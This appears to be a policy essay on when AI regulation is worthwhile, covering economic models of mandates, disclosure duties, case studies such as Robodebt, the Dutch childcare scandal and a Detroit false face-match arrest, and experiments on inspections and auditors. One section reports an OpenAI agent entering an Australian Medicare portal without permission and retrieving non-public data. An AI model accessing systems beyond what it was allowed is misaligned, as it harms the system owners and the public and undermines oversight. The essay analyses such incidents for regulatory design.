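The case for regulation looks strongest for the benefits agency. Few claimants will sue, and the officials who chose the software don't pay the damages, so even a successful lawsuit may change little. The conditions favour a narrower mandate for the bank, such as a duty to test for differences between groups. The bank's own losses give it reason to make the model accurate overall, but neither profit nor lawsuits are likely to correct the harm that this duty would cover. The grid operator couldn't pay for a disaster, which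 is a good reason to regulate the worst failures, although the regulator would need the operator's help to write a sensible standard.

Shavell's model may overstate how effective regulation is, because it assumes that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. But under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. However, an extension of the model supports regulation on the grounds that a regulator may know about a common danger that firms underestimate. For instance, an authority that receives incident reports from many banks could notice that a widely used AI model fails in a way no single bank has seen often enough to worry about.

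### What regulators do not know

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because AI systems differ greatly from one another and change quickly, and developers usually understand them better than regulators do. For example, a model that is banned from using race can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes. Coglianese and Crum warn that such blunt rules can even prevent developers from finding and fixing the problem.

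The objection is strongest for mandates on general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests remain reasonable for narrow tasks, such as automatic braking in a car. Face matching and credit scoring are fairly narrow too. A regulator could set a maximum rate of false matches without knowing how the software works, but it would struggle to write a similar limit for a chatbot that advises claimants on any question they ask. A regulator's limited knowledge is therefore a better argument against requiring a particular technique than against requiring a particular result.

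Required techniques also go out of date. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that a rule that names a technology can remove the incentive to look for a cheaper one. A bank required to use a particular bias test would have little reason to develop a better one, because it would still have to pay for the old test.

The fixed costs of a mandate favour large firms. If documentation and audits cost every vendor €300,000 a year, a vendor with 100 customers must recover €3,000 from each, while a vendor with a single customer must recover all €300,000 from that one. Small vendors may leave the market, and the remaining vendors can then charge more. Exempting small vendors would avoid this, but a small vendor's fraud-scoring software can harm as many claimants as a large vendor's. Governments might do better to pay for shared test data, which would lower the fixed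 cost without lowering the standard.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even a mandate that everyone obeys can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as scoring benefit claims. The game proceeds in five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
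2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the safety further if it wants to or has to, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms share as agreed.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Each of two firms pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, and the product's revenue equals its total safety. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

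Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, just below the product's current safety level of 0.5. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone. The specialist earns 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049, which is slightly better than walking away. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

That drop is tiny, but other minimums lower safety more. If the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, while one above 0.5 raises safety until it becomes so demanding that the firms give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety in this version of the game whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

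Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms couldn't reliably agree to this on their own, because once the developer had built its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer knows this. Regulation makes the specialist's commitment to reach 1 credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask to be regulated.

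The backfiring result depends on the strong assumptions that customers notice safety and pay for it, that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out, and that both firms obey the rule. One of the main arguments for a mandate is that customers often can't notice safety, and the specialist may be unable to fix a fault deep in the underlying model. A developer that sells to hundreds of industries also may not change its model just because one of them faces a weak rule. However, in one simulation with three specialists, a minimum safety standard for specialists alone still reduced safety for two of them.

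No one has shown that real developers behave this way, so the model is more useful as a warning about how to design mandates than as an argument against them. It suggests setting any minimum above what firms already achieve and applying it to developers as well as to those who adapt their AI systems. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the White House memorandum, which sets no minimum level of safety. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and vendors could similarly leave the testing to their customers.

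### Requiring firms to plan

Regulators who know too little to prescribe a technique or a result can use management-based regulation, which leaves firms to plan their own precautions. Coglianese and Lazer compare this approach with technology-based rules, which specify the equipment or steps a firm must use, and performance-based rules, which set a result the firm must achieve. Management-based rules apply earlier, when the firm is planning.

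A performance limit works well when the regulator can measure results at low cost, and prescribing a technology works well when firms are similar and their technology is stable. Management-based regulation is most useful when results are hard to measure and firms differ.

Food safety is an example of regulation that requires companies to design their own controls. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals little about bacteria. Since the 1990s, processing plants have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, decide where to control them, set limits at those points, and record what they do when something exceeds a limit. The plants choose the limits and methods themselves. The AI Act's duty to manage risk follows similar logic.

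Coglianese and Lazer show that a duty to plan is sometimes enough by itself. A firm doesn't know what it will find until it has paid for the planning. Suppose planning costs €50,000, and the firm sees a one in four chance of finding an improvement that would earn it €100,000. The expected gain is only €25,000, so the firm doesn't plan. If the law requires it to plan and it finds the improvement, it will adopt the improvement voluntarily. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this effect by requiring factories to plan reductions but not to carry them out.

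The firm in the earlier example, however, would file its plan and do nothing, because the precaution identified in the plan costs €300,000 and saves the firm only €200,000. When a harm falls mainly on outsiders, the law has to enforce the precaution as well as the planning.

Coglianese and Crum would have firms document an AI system's uses and goals, identify its possible failures, and follow their own procedures for reducing the risks. They cite studies that link earlier rules that required firms to plan to reductions in toxic air pollution and food-borne illness. This is encouraging, but it is harder to tell whether a fraud score has become fairer than to measure pollutants or bacteria, so a firm or regulator may not notice when an AI plan isn't working.

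Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms can come to "go through the motions". An inspector can quickly check that a plan exists and has every required heading, but judging its quality takes knowledge that the regulator lacks. That lack of knowledge is the reason for using a management-based rule, and it also makes the rule hard to enforce. Once firms learn what inspectors look for, they may give the writing to compliance staff, and the engineers may stop reading the plans. Coglianese and Crum recommend audits by regulators or third parties who have access to information about how the firm trained and runs the system. Without such audits, a management-based mandate could easily have most of the costs of safety regulation and few of the benefits.

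### Why disclosure duties fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that duties to publish information about training data can fail at three stages, although disclosure looks like a less expensive way to help buyers and the public judge a system.

A mandate may require firms to publish the wrong information for an audit. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, but an auditor would need the full data or a large random sample to judge whether the data represent the people a system will affect.

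Enforcement may be weak. AB 2013 doesn't assign a specific agency to check the summaries. Shen and colleagues expect cases to proceed under California's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But an honest summary could give a copyright holder evidence for a much larger lawsuit, so a developer may be better off saying little and risking the penalty. Enforcement was also a problem for food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it gave up checking labels by random sampling.

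Even accurate information may not change a company's behaviour unless customers understand it, have an alternative, and switch in large enough numbers. Bank customers can sometimes switch, but benefits claimants and police suspects can't. In public services and policing, disclosure has to work through courts, journalists, researchers and elections, which requires more detail than a consumer label contains.

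Agencies and companies often resist openness, arguing that it would help people cheat the system or expose trade secrets. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reply that these claims are sometimes valid, but that agencies and companies can also use them to hide bad decisions. They treat public agencies and some private firms as agents that are supposed to act for the public but have their own interests.

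Their solution is to disclose in stages. An organisation would first disclose its error rates and how they differ between groups, which wouldn't reveal valuable code or teach anyone to cheat. A large disparity would then create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. The invented fraud score, which wrongly flagged 7.5% of honest minority claimants and 4% of honest majority claimants, would probably prompt a demand for further disclosure. Staged disclosure seems more useful than a general summary because it directs attention to systems that show signs of trouble. But someone must still verify the error rates and decide how large a disparity is too large.

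### Conditions and sizes

Theory can state fairly precisely when a mandate is worthwhile. Let B be the yearly harm a precaution prevents, s the share of that harm the firm would bear, c the cost of the precaution, and k the added cost of paperwork and enforcement. A mandate that firms obey benefits society if

s × B < c and c + k < B

The first condition means that the firm wouldn't act voluntarily, and the second that the harm prevented is worth the total cost. The numbers can't come from theory, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. In the worked example, if the precaution reduced the chance of failure by a quarter instead of half, it would save €250,000, less than the €300,000 it costs even without paperwork.

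The chance of failure matters just as much. Even with no paperwork, the mandate in the example helps only if that chance is between 0.6% and 1.5% a year. Below 0.6% the precaution costs more than it saves, and above 1.5% the firm would take it anyway. An authority that monitored 100 such systems for a year would expect 0.6 failures at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher one, too few to tell the two rates apart. Over ten years it would expect 6 or 15, but few AI systems stay the same for that long.

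## Failures in deployed systems and what a mandate would have changed

There are too few known failures to estimate the probabilities for this calculation, but they show how long faults can last, who knew about them and what might have stopped them. In most of the best-documented cases, the organisation was already breaking a law or rule when it caused the harm, so a new mandate would have helped mainly by exposing the breach sooner or forcing someone to act on it.

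### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff could not see why an application had scored highly, so they had little chance of noticing that nationality had contributed.

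Much of the harm came from what the authority did after the model produced a score. It often treated a small mistake, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming the whole allowance, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. It is unclear how many of them the model flagged, because the authority also investigated all customers of childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud.

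Outsiders needed years to uncover this. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over its treatment of 232 families. A lawyer for the parents, several journalists and two members of parliament kept demanding answers. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

Privacy law already forbade part of the conduct. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. But the country's highest administrative court had accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019, and an AI mandate would not have changed it. Even a model that detected errors perfectly would have flagged honest parents for investigation because they had forgotten a signature.

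A risk assessment was the duty most likely to catch the nationality problem, since anyone who read the list of inputs could have questioned why nationality was there. But officials who thought it was a useful sign of fraud might have said so in the assessment and kept using it. An outside auditor would probably have been harder to convince. Incident reporting looks weaker because, under the European Commission's draft guidance, the tax authority would have had to report only once it accepted that its own system had broken the law, which took it years.

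### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the government divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income reports that recipients had to file. If the two differed, the government automatically raised a debt.

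To see the error, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly report no income and receive A$6,500. Their average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The software would therefore calculate a debt of A$5,850 for a person who owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people who claim benefits between jobs rarely earn a steady income.

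Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and that some took out loans or drained their retirement savings to pay. In *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, Field puts the number of debts at more than 400,000, perhaps because not every notice led to a debt. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

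Australia's Robodebt scheme was already unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, reports the commission's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in the Social Security Act. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Only when it faced litigation did the government settle a class action and cancel all debts based on averaging, in 2020.

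#### Whether an AI law would apply

Most AI laws would probably not have covered Robodebt. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's division of annual income by 26. The White House memorandum M-25-21 has a similar exclusion. Canada's directive would cover such a system because it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including rule-based software.

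The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme treated automated decision-making and data matching as features of the scheme. Those features seem a better guide to the danger than whether the software used machine learning. A benefits agency subject only to an AI mandate could avoid the mandate's duties by choosing a cruder method. For public services, at least, the Canadian definition looks clearly better.

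Mandatory testing would have exposed the fault quickly. An official could have taken a few hundred past recipients with complete payslips and compared the debts calculated by averaging with what they actually owed. The case for mandatory audits is weaker, because outside bodies did examine the scheme but lacked either the power or the determination to stop it.

Documentation might also have mattered, though more for accountability than for prevention. Information Age says that people knew the method was illegal, so if a legal assessment had been required, officials would have had to either admit this or sign something false. Because the Royal Commission had so little direct evidence of what had happened, it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. A signed assessment would have made it easier to establish who accepted the risk.

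### A false face match in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, but he had been nowhere near it. The most detailed account is *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the ACLU, a civil-rights organisation whose lawyers represented Williams.

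Police had sent a blurry still from the shop's security camera to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned Williams's expired driving-licence photo as a possible match. Detroit officers then showed a line-up including that photo to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor footage. The contractor's choice therefore added almost no independent evidence. According to the ACLU, the detective who applied for the arrest warrant left out facts that would have warned the magistrate about both the software match and the line-up.

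The US Constitution already required probable cause for an arrest, and Williams's lawsuit argued that police had none. The parties settled in June 2024 before any court ruled on the claim, and Detroit admitted no liability. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that the city agreed to pay $300,000.

The settlement also changed police rules. The court order, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes them as attachments:

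- Officers may search for a face only when investigating a violent crime, such as robbery or homicide, or the most serious kind of home invasion.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead, and the unit must reject an unsuitable photo.
- A match cannot justify an arrest, even together with a line-up identification. Officers need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up, and the officer running it must not know who the suspect is.
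- Two senior officers must give written approval before an arrest or a warrant request.

Several of these rules would have stopped Williams's arrest. The first would have prevented the search altogether, because the crime was shoplifting.

The department also had to audit all arrests and warrants that followed a face-recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The department does this audit itself, through its civil rights division. The court can enforce the settlement for four years, during which the police may not propose weaker rules.

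The terms include neither a maximum error rate nor an accuracy test for the software. This omission matters less than it may seem, because a laboratory test on clear photographs would have been a poor guide to accuracy on a blurry one. Rules for the deployer were more useful here than rules for the provider. But a general instruction to be careful would not have been enough. According to a police statement in Fox 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the department adopted a policy after the Williams incident that required three sign-offs and treated a match only as a tip. Yet in 2023, after another false match, Detroit police arrested a woman for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

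The EU's AI Act might not have protected Williams either. It forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial recognition match, but Detroit could have argued that it also relied on the line-up. The Act requires two people to check a match, but both would have used the same poor photo. A single wrongful arrest may not trigger incident reporting, because the Commission's draft guidance counts a rights breach only if it is "on a large scale".

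WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology* reported in 2024 that the ACLU knew of three wrongful arrests involving face recognition in Detroit, all of Black people. The Washington Post counted at least eight across the United States by January 2025, and reporters have found others since, including one in New York. There is no official national count, and the real number is probably higher because suspects often don't learn that police used face recognition. Detroit's new weekly reports will not settle the number even for that city, because they must give the number of searches and leads but not how many leads named the wrong person.

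### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital tried to fill 212 customer orders and instead sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, traced the error to an unused function that Knight had left in its software and accidentally broken in 2005. In July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and this set off the old function, which could not tell when an order was complete.

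The disruption affected customers and other traders, but Knight itself bore most of the loss. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The usual argument about externalities therefore explains little here, because Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure but did not know how exposed it was.

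Knight Capital was already subject to a mandate. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to keep controls on the orders they send. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that these controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight had no adequate check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and it had not linked the account that received the trades to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure.

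Knight did review its controls, but the SEC found that the review mostly listed existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Coglianese and Crum fear that management-based rules will produce this kind of empty compliance. Before the market opened on the day of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Nobody acted on them, though Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

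Proper testing of the new code would probably have caught the fault, and a working automatic limit would have contained it. The rule already covered both, but no one outside the firm checked them before the failure. The case became the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight accepted a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, an amount equal to about 70 seconds of its losses that morning.

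A new AI law would have added very little, because Knight's router followed fixed instructions. The financial uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act are also limited to credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and do not include share trading.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally entered an Australian government website without permission: Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

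| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

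The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models entered at least four Australian government websites, including the portal. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that the access had occurred during internal training and evaluation.

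The government commissioned a review from its own agencies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Uncertainty about how novel the incident was delayed any wider response.

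#### Which duties would have reached OpenAI

Services Australia did not buy, deploy or know about the agent, so a law requiring public agencies to assess, test and audit their own AI would not have covered it. The agency did have cybersecurity duties, and an earlier official audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had found it poorly placed to keep running or recover after a significant cyber incident. Better security might have kept the agent out, but only duties on the developer could have addressed the agent itself.

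A mandate could require a developer to assess and test whether an internal agent stays within its permissions before giving it internet access, and to monitor the agent while it runs. Monitoring matters because OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to find the incident, and a reporting deadline cannot start until someone notices. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. The parliamentary inquiry in that report also wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies, which would amount to a continuous audit.

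A reporting duty would have shortened the next delay. Under a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward by almost four weeks. The duty would also need to specify who receives the report. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where its email went unread for almost 36 hours.

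Existing laws on AI developers might not have required them to report the breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably not cover it, because it injured nobody and involved no known deception of the developer. Europe's duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models comes closer to covering it, but lawyers disagree about how far that duty reaches. Reporting was voluntary in Australia, as OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament, and both said they would welcome a legal duty (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The government has since promised to introduce such a duty.

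It is harder to say whether the entry itself broke the law. A person who did the same on purpose could face prosecution for unauthorised access, but such offences usually depend on what the person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend any unauthorised access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically committed a crime. This is the only case here that may reflect a gap in the law rather than a failure to enforce it in time.

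### Critical infrastructure

Investigators have publicly attributed very few failures of power, water or transport networks to AI. Ordinary software has failed, as in the North American blackout of 2003, when an alarm system stopped working. But the AI incidents that drew most attention in 2026 involved agents entering websites and company systems.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected, so the idea of an AI-enabled attack has no support. Microsoft also said AI did not cause its outage.

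There was an indirect link to AI, because organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty repairs can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such work for the National Security Agency's outage. Rules for AI safety components would not apply to a failed repair of ordinary software, but general duties to test changes and report disruptions could.

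There are several possible reasons why few failures are documented. Operators may mostly use AI for forecasts and advice, with engineers and older protective equipment limiting the effects of errors. Failures may also not become public, since companies often report them to authorities in confidence, or investigators may record a "software fault" without asking what kind of software it was.

A short record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones, especially when the number of AI systems in use in critical infrastructure is uncertain. The case for a mandate there therefore rests mainly on the size of the possible harm and on experience with other technology.

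### What case reports leave out

These cases became famous because somebody investigated them. Williams's lawyers obtained police records, a Royal Commission investigated Robodebt, and Knight's losses were impossible to hide. If a credit model wrongly refused a few hundred people a year, each would receive an ordinary rejection letter. The lack of an equally famous lending scandal is therefore poor evidence that banks' models are fairer than those of benefits agencies.

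Systems that work well rarely attract an inquiry, so case reports cannot give a failure rate. Eight wrongful arrests would be 1% of 800 arrests that followed a face match, but only 0.01% of 80,000. These rates might justify quite different rules, but no national total of such arrests exists, so we cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Hindsight also makes the remedy look too easy. Now that the nationality input is known, it is obvious what a Dutch risk assessor should have asked about it. In 2013, an assessor would have seen it as one entry in a list, while under pressure from politicians who wanted less fraud. The assessor might have asked the right question, accepted a bad answer or never reached that entry.

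Nobody can observe what a mandate would have done in a case where none applied. Knight failed despite operating under a mandate, but firms whose controls stopped a similar error that year never made the news. To estimate a mandate's effect, researchers have to compare similar organisations with and without it, or assign inspections and reviews at random.

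## Experiments on inspections, auditors and human reviewers

Few researchers have made such comparisons, and the best experiments concern factories rather than AI. Every factory in these experiments already had to obey the rules, and only the enforcement varied. The results therefore show whether an inspection or a more independent auditor reduces harm, but not whether the rules themselves were worth having. Experiments with AI mostly test one safeguard, a person who reviews the system's recommendations.

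### Workplace inspections in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the inspectors too much credit. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency also inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries, which allows a fairer comparison.

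*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

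"No detectable job loss" is a fair description, but the study estimated the effect on sales much less precisely than the effect on jobs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) put the effect on employment between a fall of 0.5% and a rise of 5.8%, and the effect on sales between a fall of 8.4% and a rise of 8.8%. The study could therefore have missed a fairly serious loss of business.

The study was also not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but did not have the list it drew them from, and so had to find comparable firms themselves. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

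The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal safety agency had used to select some of the country's most hazardous workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The study found no significant effect on sales, jobs or business survival.

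Even a 3% reduction can be worth paying for. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, excluding what firms spent on improvements. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery.

The California researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because firms' injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often make firms keep better records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. Levine notes that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reports of AI incidents will probably also rise after a mandate begins. An authority would need a second measure,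 such as a test it repeats every year, to tell whether reporting had improved or the systems had become worse.

### Paying and checking auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), well below the cost of taking all the measurements properly, so some auditors presumably made up readings.

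In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement for two years and left the rest under the existing system.

| Feature | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
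| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Spot checks | Almost none | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. The flat fee covered the cost of the work and did not depend on the result. Auditors who invented readings risked being caught by the spot checks, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to work best together. For instance, a higher fee without spot checks would not stop a plant from secretly paying its auditor more.

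Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%. The old reports were especially inaccurate for soot and dust, where auditors put 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers who repeated the measurements put 59% over it.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the problem, rather than a few dishonest firms.

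Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Duflo and colleagues found that the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

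The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

This limits what AI regulators can conclude from Gujarat. The EU will assign assessors to some companies but still make those companies pay for them. This resembles the first of Gujarat's changes without the other three, and nobody has tested whether it works alone. Regulators could apply one other lesson at little expense by asking what an audit cost. If the fee would not cover the staff time needed to run the tests, the auditor probably didn't run them all.

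### More inspections, little less pollution

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested whether Gujarat simply needed more government inspections. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required officials to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that officials were more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to find the extreme polluters. The extra inspections looked like a success only when judged by the number of inspections and citations. An AI authority that measured its success by the number of audits or warning letters could be misled in the same way.

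The extra visits achieved little partly because officials already had a fair idea which plants to visit. They inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to pollute most ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison. But the officials' information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

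California's random inspections seem to have worked better. One possible reason is that an inspector can see an unguarded machine and order a repair, while cutting a factory's emissions may require expensive equipment. California also limited its random inspections to dangerous industries. For AI, this suggests inspecting at random among systems already under suspicion, such as fraud scores that many people have successfully appealed. A new authority with no complaints or incident reports to guide it might begin with a random sample of all systems, mainly to learn where the problems are.

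### People who review AI recommendations

The EU's AI Act and the White House memorandum both rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Experiments give mixed results on whether reviewers catch them, and very few took place in a working benefits office, bank or police force.

In an early experiment from 2019, Green and Chen gave people information about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing it also tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, but Stevenson (2018) studied judges in Kentucky and found that they adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back towards their old habits, a change that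 a short experiment would have missed.

#### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most relevant experiment for banks, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.

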